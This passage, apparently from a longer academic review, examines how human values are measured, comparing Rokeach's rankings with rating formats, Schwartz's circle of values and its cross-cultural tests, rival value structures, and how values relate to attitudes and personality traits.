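Both descriptions can be true. Suppose one value falls from fourth place to twelfth, the eight values it passes each rise one place, and the other nine stay where they are. Then Σd² is 64 + 8 = 72, and rho between the two national orders is 1 − 432/5,814, or .93. The order as a whole has barely changed, yet a value that was near the top is now in the lower half. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of change matters. The whole order is better evidence of whether people's answers mean anything,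 but the fall of equality could matter more to American politics than the stability of the other seventeen values.

The fall in equality's ranking is hard to reconcile with Rokeach's theory, in which values support attitudes. If equality had really become less important to Americans, their antiracist attitudes should have weakened too. Other national surveys instead found large increases in these attitudes over the same period, although support for putting racial integration into practice was much lower and more variable.

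The rankings allow a less alarming interpretation. Because they are ipsative, equality could have fallen without anyone caring less about it, if people came to care more about other things, such as their families' security. The word's associations may also have changed. Someone who supported equal treatment but disliked particular integration policies might have ranked equality lower once the word reminded him of those policies. Separate ratings of each value over the same years could have tested the first explanation by showing whether equality fell or other values rose.

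### What the words mean to respondents

Gibbins and Walker gave 71 people various interpretations of each of the eighteen terminal values and asked which ones matched what they had been thinking while completing the survey. A factor analysis of the interpretations found more than one factor of meaning for every value except one. Respondents therefore differed in what they took the values to mean, as well as in how important they considered them.

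Some of the official descriptions can be read in different ways. Family security is described as "taking care of loved ones", which could make one parent think of a steady income and another of a safe neighbourhood. Equality is described as "brotherhood and equal opportunity for all", which combines a feeling with a policy and leaves out equality of income. A socialist and a defender of free markets could both rank equality high, so the ranking is a doubtful measure of the difference between them.

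The study's sample of seventy-one people is small for factor analysis, and respondents who see a list of interpretations may recognise some that had not occurred to them at the time. Abstract words can also be useful without having a single meaning. But the results make it risky to assume that two people with the same ranking have the same values.

Gibbins and Walker also argued from their results that the values on the survey appear largely independent because the survey measures each one badly. Low reliability reduces correlations, as it did in the 1934 study of children's honesty. Rokeach could take low correlations as a sign that he had chosen distinct values, but they cannot show this unless the measurements are good.

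Feather and Peay in 1975 and Johnston in 1995 also looked for a smaller set of dimensions underlying the thirty-six values, but no consistent set has emerged. The results may depend on whether people rate or rank the values. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes a 1977 study in which Vinson and colleagues needed three times as many factors to account for ratings of Rokeach's values as for rankings. Some of that difference may come from their statistics, however, because they did not allow for the fact that ranks always add up to the same total.

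Rokeach's division into terminal and instrumental values has somewhat better support. In *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey for Four Diverse Samples*, Posner and Munson (1980) replaced the ranks with ratings, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. Among students, parents, businessmen and members of the general population, the factors clearly indicated two categories of values. This need not mean that people think of ends and conduct as different kinds of thing, because the survey's format may partly explain the result. Rokeach's terminal values are nouns and his instrumental values are adjectives, and respondents see them in separate lists. A stronger test would use the same grammatical form for both kinds of value and mix them in one list.

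### Rankings against ratings

Ranking makes people choose between values, while rating lets them score each value separately and give them all top marks. Defenders of ranking argue that life requires similar choices, since people often have to give up some of one value to get more of another. Critics reply that two values may matter equally to a person, in which case a ranking creates a difference that does not exist. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that ranking takes about three times as long as rating.

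Several studies of Rokeach's values have found that ranking and rating produce much the same average order for a group. The two orders agree much less for individuals, mainly because ratings allow ties. Rankings are slightly more stable when people repeat the survey, but they may not be more informative, since Rankin and Grube found in 1980 that ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things.

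*The Measurement of Values for Children* reports a large experiment whose results favoured ranking over rating. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a question about thirteen qualities in children, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. In the ranking versions, people chose the three most desirable qualities and the single most desirable, then the three least important and the single least important. In the rating version, they rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The analysis covered 655 parents who ranked and 318 who rated.

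On average, the two groups of parents put the qualities in almost the same order. Honesty came first and acting as a boy or girl should came last in both formats, and the two orders correlated at .966. But the relations among the qualities were very different. In the rankings, self-directed qualities, such as good judgement and curiosity, were at the opposite end of a single dimension from obedience, good manners and cleanliness. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity formed two factors with a positive correlation of .68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

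The paper attributes the positive correlation to differences in how people use rating scales. Some parents rate nearly everything as very important while others give few high ratings, so all the ratings rise and fall together. That is plausible, but some parents may want children who both obey and think for themselves, and a ranking doesn't let them say so. The single dimension in the rankings is also partly a product of the ranking format, and it fitted the data only loosely.

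To compare the formats fairly, the researchers calculated a contrast between self-direction and conformity from the ratings. They then tested how well parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted the contrast in each format. These characteristics explained 44 per cent of the variation in the rankings and 27 per cent in the ratings. Education was the strongest predictor in both.

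This result and Rankin and Grube's do not necessarily conflict. Earlier research had suggested that middle-class parents favour self-direction and working-class parents favour conformity, so the experiment tested a theory about how parents choose between the two. Ranking is well suited to that, but less suited to predicting actions that depend on how much someone cares about a value in absolute terms, such as giving money to a cause. The paper warns against applying its conclusions to other kinds of values.

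Lee, Soutar and Louviere tested a third format, best-worst choice, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*. Respondents saw several small sets of values and picked only the most and least important in each. The researchers scored each value by subtracting its "least important" picks from its "most important" picks and dividing the result by the number of times it appeared. They used ten broad types of value from a later survey by Shalom Schwartz and randomly assigned 404 Australians to the best-worst task and 202 to the usual ratings.

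Both groups put benevolence first and power last. The best-worst questionnaire took twelve minutes less on average, but it had eleven sets of choices while the other had 57 items to rate, so the tasks differed in length as well as format. The researchers also asked how often people did twenty things, two for each type of value, and correlated the answers with the value scores. Of the 200 correlations with the raw ratings, 111 were significant, but 86 of those were with behaviour that was expected to go with a different value. The best-worst scores produced 28 such mismatches.

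Much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the ratings for each person's general tendency to give high or low answers, which reduced the mismatches to 20. Researchers often make such an adjustment by subtracting a person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. The adjusted ratings then add up to zero for everyone, so they are ipsative, like ranks. Best-worst scores are ipsative too, because every set contributes one choice of "most" and one of "least". These methods are easier for respondents than ranking eighteen values at once, but they cannot distinguish a person who cares deeply about everything on the list from one who cares about very little of it.

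## Rating studies and Schwartz's circle of values

Rokeach's survey has thirty-six values, but he said little about how they are related. In 1987 the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky used the survey to look for a structure. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that they mapped the values, placing more closely correlated ones nearer each other, and that the result was a circle. Schwartz later developed a theory of why values should form a circle, as well as questionnaires that ask people to rate values instead of ranking them.

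### Ten values and the goals behind them

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Rokeach had defined a value as a belief, so he had to appeal to the self to explain how values motivate action. Schwartz's definition avoids this problem because goals motivate by nature, but people also have many goals that nobody would call values. Schwartz replies that values are more general than these other goals, and that a narrower goal, such as a personal project, may express values in one part of life.

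Schwartz also dropped the division between terminal and instrumental values because he found no trace of it in his data. In 1989 Weishut asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate a list in which sixteen values appeared as both nouns and adjectives. The two forms received almost the same ratings and correlated almost equally with the teachers' attitudes. This strengthens the suspicion that the format of Rokeach's survey helped to produce the two categories that Posner and Munson found.

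Schwartz distinguished values by the kind of goal each expresses. He reasoned that all people and societies must cope with three requirements: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. People turn these requirements into goals they can name and discuss. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two requirements, since coordination and group functioning both suffer if people do not restrain impulses that would hurt others.

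| Value | Goal | Examples | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Interaction, group |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Interaction, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life | Biological |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life | Biological |
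| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity | Biological, interaction |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice | Biological, group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Helpful, honest | All three |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Devout, humble | Group |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or violating norms | Obedient, polite | Interaction, group |
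| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Social order, clean | All three |

This derivation makes the ten values less arbitrary than a list chosen partly by intuition, but it does not determine how many there should be. Power and achievement, for instance, come from the same two requirements, which give no reason to count them as two values rather than one.

### Why the values should form a circle

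Schwartz arranged the ten values by what tends to happen when people act on them. People who pursue their own success often neglect others who need their help, so achievement should conflict with benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation should conflict with tradition. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead to behaviour that a person's close group approves of.

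Comparing all the pairs this way gives the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, security, and back to power. Tradition shares a segment with conformity but lies further from the centre. Two contrasts summarise the circle. *Openness to change* (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition), and *self-enhancement* (power and achievement) is opposite *self-transcendence* (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

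Neighbouring values shade into each other like colours on a colour wheel, so Schwartz regards the boundaries between them as a matter of convenience. If he is right, the number of values depends on where researchers choose to draw those boundaries.

Researchers can also use the circle to predict how all ten values will relate to a behaviour. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives the example of voting for a left-wing party. If such voting correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the correlations for the other values should fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. This is a stricter test than a prediction about one value because it can fail in more ways.

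Values that are compatible in Schwartz's theory can still conflict, because the theory only describes what usually happens. Freedom belongs to self-direction and equality to universalism, which are neighbours on the circle. Yet Rokeach's political model and Tetlock's study of British politicians both depended on freedom and equality often conflicting. A person may find both appealing for much the same reasons and still have to choose between them when voting on a tax.

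### Rating words and rating portraits

The Schwartz Value Survey presents 56 values in two lists, with a short explanation of each value. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 ("of supreme importance") through 0 ("not important") to −1 ("opposed to my values"). The scale includes a negative score because people in one culture may reject what people in another prize. Before rating each list, respondents choose the values that matter most and least to them, which gives them two fixed points on the scale.

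Schwartz shared the objection that a ranking separates values that may matter equally. He also thought people seldom weigh values against each other as sharply as a ranking requires. They may notice one value in a situation and overlook the other.

Schwartz's second instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, uses short descriptions of people instead of abstract words. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait describes a man who wants to give the orders and have others follow them, and respondents who say they resemble him score higher on power. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values* that the concrete wording suits people with little schooling. Critics object that the format may measure personality instead of values, which a later section discusses.

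The questionnaire has a version with 40 portraits and one with 21. The European Social Survey, a large survey held every two years, has used the shorter version since 2002. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale* (2025) presents a new version of this short form. Its developers interviewed people from various migration backgrounds in several languages to see whether they understood the portraits the same way. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, used the new version in 2025, including with a sample of refugees.

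### From ratings to a map

The usual analysis has three steps. In the first, called *centring*, researchers subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, though some skip this step.

| Value | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Ana, centred | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 7 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Self-direction | 6 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
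| Power | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's ratings are all two points higher than Ben's, and centring removes the difference. This is right if Ana just gives higher ratings than Ben when they care equally about a value. But if Ben cares less about all four values, centring removes a real difference between them.

Next, the researcher correlates each pair of values across all respondents. Differences like the one between Ana and Ben raise every raw correlation, even between opposing values, as happened with the parents' ratings of children's qualities.

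The last step is *multidimensional scaling*, which turns the correlations into a map. A computer program places highly correlated values close together and less correlated ones farther apart, much as one could reconstruct a country's map from a table of distances between its towns. The program usually cannot match every distance at once, and a figure called Stress measures the mismatch. Researchers then look for lines that divide the map into the regions the theory predicts.

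Centring, like ranking, makes some negative correlation inevitable, because everyone's scores have the same total. If ten value scores add up to zero and vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/9, or about −.11. (In practice the total is only approximately zero, because researchers usually centre on all the questionnaire's items and some values have more items than others.) A modest negative correlation between centred power and centred benevolence is therefore not enough to show that the two conflict.

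But the arithmetic fixes only the average correlation. It cannot explain why achievement correlates more highly with power than with benevolence. If the arithmetic were the only influence, every pair would correlate at about −.11 and all ten values would be equally far from one another. A program fitting equally distant points onto a flat surface tends to arrange them in rough rings, in no particular order. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, likewise note that multidimensional scaling is biased towards circular structures. The evidence for Schwartz's theory is therefore the order of the values on the map, not its round shape.

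### What changes without centring

*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) compared raw and centred ratings in six samples, the largest being the 2012 European Social Survey, with 54,673 people in 29 countries. The values formed the predicted circle in all six samples, whether the ratings were raw or centred, so centring does not create the circle.

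Centring seems to make the circle rounder. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, centred ratings fitted better than raw ones in every sample. Among 327 British psychology students, for example, Stress was .155 for centred ratings and .195 for raw ones. But when the program could place the values freely, raw ratings fitted better in every sample (.078 against .128 for the same students). In their abstract, Borg and Bardi mention only that centring lowers Stress, which is true only of the forced circles. They had reasoned that Stress should fall if centring removes irrelevant variation, but it rose when the values were placed freely.

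The raw correlations also support only a weak form of "conflict" between opposite values. Opposites go together less than neighbours do, but the data don't show that people who embrace one value reject its opposite. In the European data, 98 per cent of the correlations among the ten values were positive, and the lowest was −.04, so people who rated power highly were hardly any less likely to rate its opposites highly too.

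Schwartz defends centring by arguing that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance. Centring can reverse a result. In the European data, Borg and Bardi found that rating security highly went with a slightly stronger sense of direction in life when they used raw ratings (.07), and a slightly weaker one when they used centred ratings (−.08). Both figures may be correct, because raw ratings measure how much people care about security, while centred ratings measure how much more they care about it than about other values.

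Borg and Bardi suggest that a person's average rating may show how far values guide that person's life in general. This average correlated .22 with having a sense of direction and .21 with optimism, but only .07 with attending religious services. These correlations fit their suggestion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that some people readily agree with flattering descriptions of themselves. Such people would give high ratings both to the portraits and to statements about their own optimism, but this habit would have less effect on how often they report attending religious services.

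### The circle in 44 countries

Schwartz's first large study, from 1992, covered 20 countries. In a map based on the average of 36 samples, each of the ten values had its own region and their order matched the theory perfectly. But an average hides differences between samples, and the theory was not wholly independent of the data, because Schwartz had changed it to fit after the position of tradition contradicted an earlier version.

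By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, and he mapped each sample separately. Most of the samples were schoolteachers or university students, so the results provide little evidence about people without much education. He counted a value as present if he could draw a boundary around a region of the map where at least 70 per cent of the items were ones he had linked to that value in advance.

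All ten values had separate regions in only 29 per cent of the samples. In 84 per cent, every value had either its own region or one it shared with a neighbour. Schwartz can fairly reply that neighbours should blend if values form a continuum, but counting both separation and mixing as successes makes the theory harder to refute.

The broad contrasts were more consistent, with openness to change opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence in 94. To test the finer order, Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn each observed circle into the predicted one. The median was 1.7, and ten samples matched perfectly. All but one sample needed significantly fewer swaps than a random order would. That is a low standard, but no other arrangement fitted as well overall. The match was somewhat closer in Western countries than in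 the Far East and South America, and Schwartz concluded that the exact order is not universal.

### Nineteen values

Since Schwartz thought the boundaries between values were partly arbitrary, he was free to draw more of them. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divide the same circle into nineteen narrower values:

- Self-direction becomes independence of thought and of action.
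- Power becomes dominance over people and control of resources.
- Security becomes personal and societal.
- Conformity becomes following rules and not upsetting others.
- Benevolence becomes caring for people and being someone they can depend on.
- Universalism becomes concern for justice, protection of nature, and tolerance.
- Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition remain single values.
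- Humility, which earlier questionnaires had mixed with tradition, and "face", meaning one's public image, are new.

A single score for a broad value can average out opposite trends that the finer divisions reveal. In an earlier Italian study, universalism's correlation with age was only .09. In the new Italian data, which score its parts separately, older people cared more about nature (.26) and justice (.17) but less about tolerance (−.13).

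Schwartz and his colleagues tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries, with three portraits for each value. The statistical model at first missed one of their standards of fit, so they dropped nine of the 57 portraits and moved another to a different value. The model then met the standard for the samples that had used a six-point scale and narrowly missed it for those that had used an eleven-point scale. Changes made after seeing the data tend to make a model's fit look better than it is. The maps gave further support, since at least 17 of the 19 values had separate regions in 80 per cent of the samples. They had started the mapping program from the predicted circle, which might have favoured the theory, but they report that a different starting point gave very similar results.

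In all 15 samples, universalism and benevolence appeared in the reverse of the predicted order, with universalism next to the conservation values and benevolence next to self-direction. As one possible explanation, Schwartz and colleagues suggest that protecting nature has become a social norm, which would move universalism towards conformity, and that their new items describe benevolence as freely chosen. A revised questionnaire has since produced the predicted order across 49 cultural groups, so the wording of the items may at least partly explain the reversal. If modest changes in wording can make two values trade places, the fine order of the circle depends on the questionnaire as well as on the people answering it.

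### Where the circle breaks down

Steinmetz and his colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's judgement of a map. They used a statistical model in which values could be unevenly spaced around the circle, and the correlation between two values fell as the angle between them grew, up to 180 degrees. They collected 318 sets of correlations, covering 251,239 people, and grouped the sets into eight clusters, each containing sets with similar patterns.

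Three clusters, containing about half of the people, fitted the circle well, but two others, containing more than a third, clearly did not. One of the two consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, and the other was a mixture from many regions. In both, the values formed two clumps, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. Instead of a circle, the values formed something close to a line from concern with oneself to concern with others and with society's expectations.

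A good statistical fit is not enough to confirm Schwartz's circle. In one cluster, made up largely of English-speaking and Latin American samples, the circular model fit well, but all ten values lay in one half of the circle, and even the values furthest apart had an estimated correlation of .62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that a general habit of giving high or low ratings dominated the answers.

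Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, investigated the collapse by studying an axis that runs diagonally across the circle, from "growth" values such as self-direction and universalism to "protection" values such as security and power. Fontaine and colleagues had already found in 2008 that these two groups of values were more strongly opposed in more developed countries. Strack and Dobewall correlated people's average centred ratings of 11 growth items with those of 15 protection items, and the correlations ranged from −.7 to −.2 across samples.

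Strack and Dobewall object that centring creates part of any such correlation. By a rough calculation, if the survey's 55 items were completely unrelated and equally variable, centring alone would give averages of 11 and 15 items a correlation of about −.31. The figure of −.2 is therefore no evidence of a conflict between growth and protection, though −.7 probably is.

One study used raw ratings from the European Social Survey, covering 98 samples from 33 countries between 2002 and 2008, to estimate how much of the variation in answers each axis of Schwartz's circle accounted for. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22 per cent in Austria in 2002 but only 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008. Its share was below 5 per cent in nine samples, which came from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, and correlated .76 with an index of social and economic development. The other axis, which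 runs from values focused on oneself to values focused on others, accounted for at least 10 per cent in every sample.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that the full circle is universal, but they do not show that Turks or Ukrainians feel no tension between safety and independence. The general tendency to give high or low ratings was stronger where the growth–protection axis was weaker (a correlation of −.71), so differences in how people answer questionnaires may have made the axis harder to detect. Agreement within a country could have the same effect. If nearly everyone puts security first, they differ too little on the axis for it to account for much variation, even if each of them feels the conflict strongly.

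Recent studies also give mixed results. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports a clear circle in survey samples of 1,523 Swiss and 1,149 British people. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, the four broad groups of values appear in the predicted order on a map of nineteen centred values. The map is rotated, but this does not matter because rotation leaves the distances between values unchanged. It matters more that some values are misplaced, with being dependable, a form of benevolence, between self-enhancement and conservation, and both kinds of security close to universalism.

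### Does the circle exist within one person?

A correlation across people describes how they differ from one another. Benevolence and power could lie on opposite sides of the map because different people care about them, even if nobody ever felt torn between the two. Schwartz's explanation, however, is about conflict within a person, when acting on one value gets in the way of another.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, addressed this with a method called *unfolding*, which puts people and values on the same map. Each person's point should lie close to the values they rate highly and far from the rest. If Ana's point is nearest to benevolence, her ratings should fall with distance from benevolence in either direction around the circle. The five samples ranged from 69 students in Britain to a representative sample of 2,261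 British residents, and included 75 students in Iran. All five produced a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and the maps represented most individuals well.

This is better evidence for Schwartz's explanation than correlations across people, but "within persons" is a slight overstatement. The method finds the single set of positions for the values that best fits everyone's ratings. It shows that most people's ratings are compatible with a common circle, but not that each person's ratings would produce the circle on their own.

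The result also depended on centring. When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw ratings, they needed a third dimension. In the sample of 69 students, a two-dimensional map of the raw ratings showed no circle, but in a three-dimensional map the circle lay nearly on a plane. People's distances from that plane correlated strongly with their average ratings (between −.76 and −.87 across the samples). The circle therefore describes which values a person favours over others, and a separate dimension is needed to describe how highly the person rates values in general.

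None of these studies observed people experiencing a conflict between values. "An exciting life" and "a varied life" may lie close together only because they mean similar things, and similarity of meaning could explain the whole circle. Schwartz himself takes a value's position on the map as evidence of its meaning. Ratings alone cannot show whether adjacent values are similar in meaning or compatible in action, because either would put them next to each other.

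### Are the ten values exhaustive?

Schwartz claims that nearly every item on earlier lists of values, from various cultures, fits one of his ten values. He also encouraged researchers in other countries to add any values they thought were missing. Almost all the additions fell into the regions he expected; chastity, for example, fell into tradition. The only exceptions were four values about good citizenship, which formed their own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

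He also checked the maps for empty areas. When he left out one of the four broad groups of values, a gap appeared where that group should have been, and the full maps had no large gaps. This is a sensible test for values that belong on the circle. It is less useful for values that differ from the others along a third dimension, because they would still appear somewhere on a flat map and could end up among values they have little to do with.

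Spirituality, the search for meaning and inner harmony, was the strongest candidate for an eleventh value. Schwartz rejected it because it formed a distinct region in only 42 per cent of samples. That decision looks less clear-cut given that he kept conformity and benevolence, which formed distinct regions in 60 and 63 per cent of samples. When those two values had no region of their own, they almost always shared one with a neighbouring value, but he does not report how often spirituality did the same.

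Health is also hard to place. It was classed as part of security, but in 45 per cent of 255 samples the health item lay far from the other security items. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that health is probably a value whose meaning varies between cultures, but they did not include it among the nineteen values. Borg, Hermann and colleagues found signs of a further value, "peace of mind", when they combined the short portrait questionnaire with a German one in a survey of 3,272 residents of Mannheim. Religion fitted into the circle but also had a component that nothing else in the circle captured. The ten values seem to cover most of what people call values, but the evidence that they are complete is weaker than the evidence for the broad contrasts.

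### Rival structures

Ronald Inglehart, whose analysis of Rokeach's rankings appears in the previous section, is better known for a theory with a single dimension, which runs from *materialist* values (economic and physical security) to *post-materialist* values (self-expression and quality of life). Inglehart held that people form these priorities in adolescence and change them little afterwards, so generations that grow up in prosperity are less materialist than their parents. His dimension resembles the axis from protection to growth, which Strack and Dobewall found to be weakest in poorer countries. One dimension might be enough for a researcher interested in economic development, but it cannot distinguish between two people who love novelty when one is ambitious and the other is tolerant.

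The Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia bases his theory on the functions of values. Values guide people towards personal goals, social goals, or central goals that lie between the two, and they express needs either for survival or for thriving. Combining the three kinds of goal with the two kinds of need gives six groups of values. Schwartz has disputed that this improves on his own theory. The two theories have much in common, since Schwartz's nineteen-value circle also contrasts a personal with a social focus, and self-protection with growth. The main difference is that Gouveia has a middle category where Schwartz has a continuous circle.

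The German sociologist Helmut Klages disagreed with Schwartz more fundamentally. He proposed three dimensions: duty and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism. Because the dimensions are largely independent, a person can score high on all of them. Klages was especially interested in "active realists", who combine traditional values with modern ones. Studies using his approach have often found that they are the most common type. Critics replied that a competent citizen should be able to set priorities among conflicting values.

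Borg and colleagues point out that much of this disagreement comes from how researchers treat the ratings. An active realist gives high ratings to both duty and self-expression. Centring turns those ratings into scores near zero, so the active realist appears to have no strong priorities.

Researchers compared the two theories by applying each one's usual statistical methods to both questionnaires in the Mannheim survey. Schwartz's methods produced similar, stable circles for both. Klages's methods produced his predicted dimensions from Schwartz's portraits but gave unstable results for the German questionnaire, which was based on Klages's work. These results favour the circle as a description of how values are related, but they do not settle whether active realists hold many values strongly or just rate everything highly.

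## Comparisons of values with attitudes, traits and goals

A map of Schwartz's values shows how they are related to one another, but it might look much the same if the questionnaires were measuring personality or people's ambitions. To find out whether values are something separate, researchers have to compare them with attitudes, traits and goals. They can compare what the concepts mean or how people score on measures of them, and the two comparisons may give different results. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things, but no survey of healthy mammals could separate them, because every healthy mammal has both. Similarly, a criterion may distinguish values from attitudes in principle without making any difference to how people answer a questionnaire.

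### Values and attitudes

Steinert reports that Rokeach distinguished values from attitudes in 1968. For Rokeach, an attitude is an organised set of factual and evaluative beliefs about one object or situation. A person's attitude to nuclear power, for example, might combine the beliefs that it is cheap, that it is dangerous and that the government should phase it out. A value is a single belief that applies to many objects and serves as a standard for judging them. Rokeach also held that people have far fewer values than attitudes, and that values influence attitudes.

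The single-belief criterion is weak because nobody has a rule for counting beliefs. "Nuclear power is bad" looks like one belief, while "equality is preferable" may turn out to be several once a person explains it. Respondents in Gibbins and Walker's study understood nearly every value on Rokeach's list in more than one way.

The number of values depends on how finely researchers divide them. Schwartz has divided the same circle of values into ten and into nineteen. Researchers could likewise reduce thousands of attitudes to a handful by sorting them into broad groups, such as attitudes to authority or to foreigners.

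It is also doubtful that only attitudes have objects. Rokeach allowed the object of an attitude to be abstract, so a favourable view of equality fits his definition of an attitude. Some researchers, including Fishbein and Ajzen in 1975, have accordingly treated values as a type of attitude. *Social Values and Norms* rejects this view, partly on the grounds that values are more general and therefore more central to a person's thinking. But generality is a matter of degree. An attitude to taxation is more general than one to inheritance tax, and nobody calls it a value for that reason.

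The idea that a value is a standard is more promising. Suppose that in 1970 two Americans, Ruth and Carl, both rank equality second on Rokeach's list. Carl is thinking of a plan to integrate his town's schools, which he supports because his own children would get a better building. Ruth thinks that nobody should be worse off because of who their parents were. Someone then asks them a question that is new to both, such as whether a firm should pay part-time staff the same hourly rate as everyone else. Ruth can start from her belief, but Carl's support for the school plan doesn't help him answer. Ruth therefore ranked a value, while Carl ranked an attitude to a policy. Because their rankings are identical, only their answers to new questions would reveal this difference.

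Some attitudes involve no standard. *Social Values and Norms* gives the example of attitudes to skiing, which need not derive from values. A person may like skiing just because it is fun.

If values are standards, they should predict many attitudes. Rokeach's and Feather's survey results suggest that they do to some extent, but the connection is loose, since equality could fall in Americans' rankings of values while antiracist attitudes spread. Oyserman describes a similar limit in research on trust in government, where people who value loyalty and authority trust the government more when thinking about defence spending, but not when thinking about health care.

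Rokeach's theory should lead us to expect loose connections between values and attitudes, because an attitude depends on factual beliefs as well as on values. For example, valuing equality might correlate .50 with supporting a minimum wage among people who think it helps the poor, and −.50 among people who think it destroys poor people's jobs. If four-fifths of the population belong to the first group, and the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole population is .8 × .50 − .2 × .50, or .30. A researcher who didn't ask about the factual beliefs would underestimate how much equality matters to these people.

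The same reasoning applies if a value is just a very abstract attitude, because people would also need factual beliefs to connect their general attitude to equality with a particular policy. We therefore can't tell from the size of the correlations whether values are a kind of attitude. A better test would be whether people apply a value consistently to questions that are new to them, as Ruth does.

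### Values and traits

Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi (2015), in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, give the usual criterion for distinguishing traits from values. Traits describe how people tend to think, feel and behave, while values express what people consider important, whether or not they act on it. We would not call a person creative if they never did or thought anything creative, but they could still value creativity.

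A timid man can prize courage. He avoids arguments and puts off giving his boss bad news, yet he admires brave people most, is ashamed when he backs down, and teaches his children to speak up. He would score low on a test of boldness but would probably rank "courageous" near the top of Rokeach's list of instrumental values.

Valuing courage is arguably a trait too, although a different one from being courageous, because the definition of a trait covers lasting patterns of thought and feeling as well as behaviour. The man's admiration and shame are such patterns. If he had neither, and never tried to be braver, there would be little reason to believe that he valued courage.

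The remaining difference is that he approves of courage but not of his timidity. As Steinert points out, people may use traits to explain what they did but do not usually use them to justify it. "I kept quiet because I'm timid" only explains the silence, while "I spoke up because someone had to defend her" gives a reason that the speaker expects others to accept.

Some researchers propose that traits are mostly inherited and values mostly learned. Parks-Leduc and colleagues think this is probably an oversimplification, because there is evidence that genes and environment influence both.

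The example of the timid man shows that a person's values may not match their traits, but not how often this happens. Most research on this question uses the *Big Five*, a model that describes personality with five broad traits: openness to experience, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. *The Big Five Personality Factors and Personal Values* (Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues, 2002) compared these traits with Schwartz's values in 246 students. Agreeable students tended to value benevolence and tradition, while open students tended to value self-direction and universalism. Extraverts tended to value achievement and stimulation, while conscientious students tended to value achievement and conformity.

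Parks-Leduc and colleagues later combined 60 studies in a meta-analysis. They calculated 50 correlations between traits and values, each based on about 54,000 people. The table gives the highest and lowest correlations for each trait, corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | Self-direction, .52 | Tradition, −.31 |
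| Agreeableness | Benevolence, .61 | Power, −.42 |
| Extraversion | Stimulation, .36 | Tradition, −.25 |
| Conscientiousness | Security, .37 | Hedonism, −.19 |
| Emotional stability | Power, .03 | Conformity, −.05 |

Only two of the 50 correlations were above .50. Agreeableness had no relation to security (.00), and emotional stability was unrelated to any of the ten values.

Parks-Leduc and colleagues predicted that traits involving more thought would be more closely related to values, because they regard values as mainly a matter of thought. The results for emotional stability, a trait that mostly concerns feelings, support this prediction. But they expected openness, the most intellectual trait, to have the strongest links, and the strongest single link was instead between agreeableness and benevolence. Similar content may be enough to explain this link, since standard descriptions of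 agreeableness include "helpful" and "forgiving", which are also among the examples of benevolence.

*Motivational Basis of Personality Traits* (2014), a smaller meta-analysis of 9,935 people in 14 countries, tested whether the links between traits and values depend on how threatening a country's conditions are, such as whether resources are scarce. The strongest links were again between openness and conservation values, which were negatively correlated, and between agreeableness and self-transcendence values, which were positively correlated. For every trait except extraversion, the links were weaker where threats were greater. One possible reason is that people in harsh conditions have less freedom to choose values that suit their personalities. Another is that the questionnaires work less well in those countries, which would lower the correlations.

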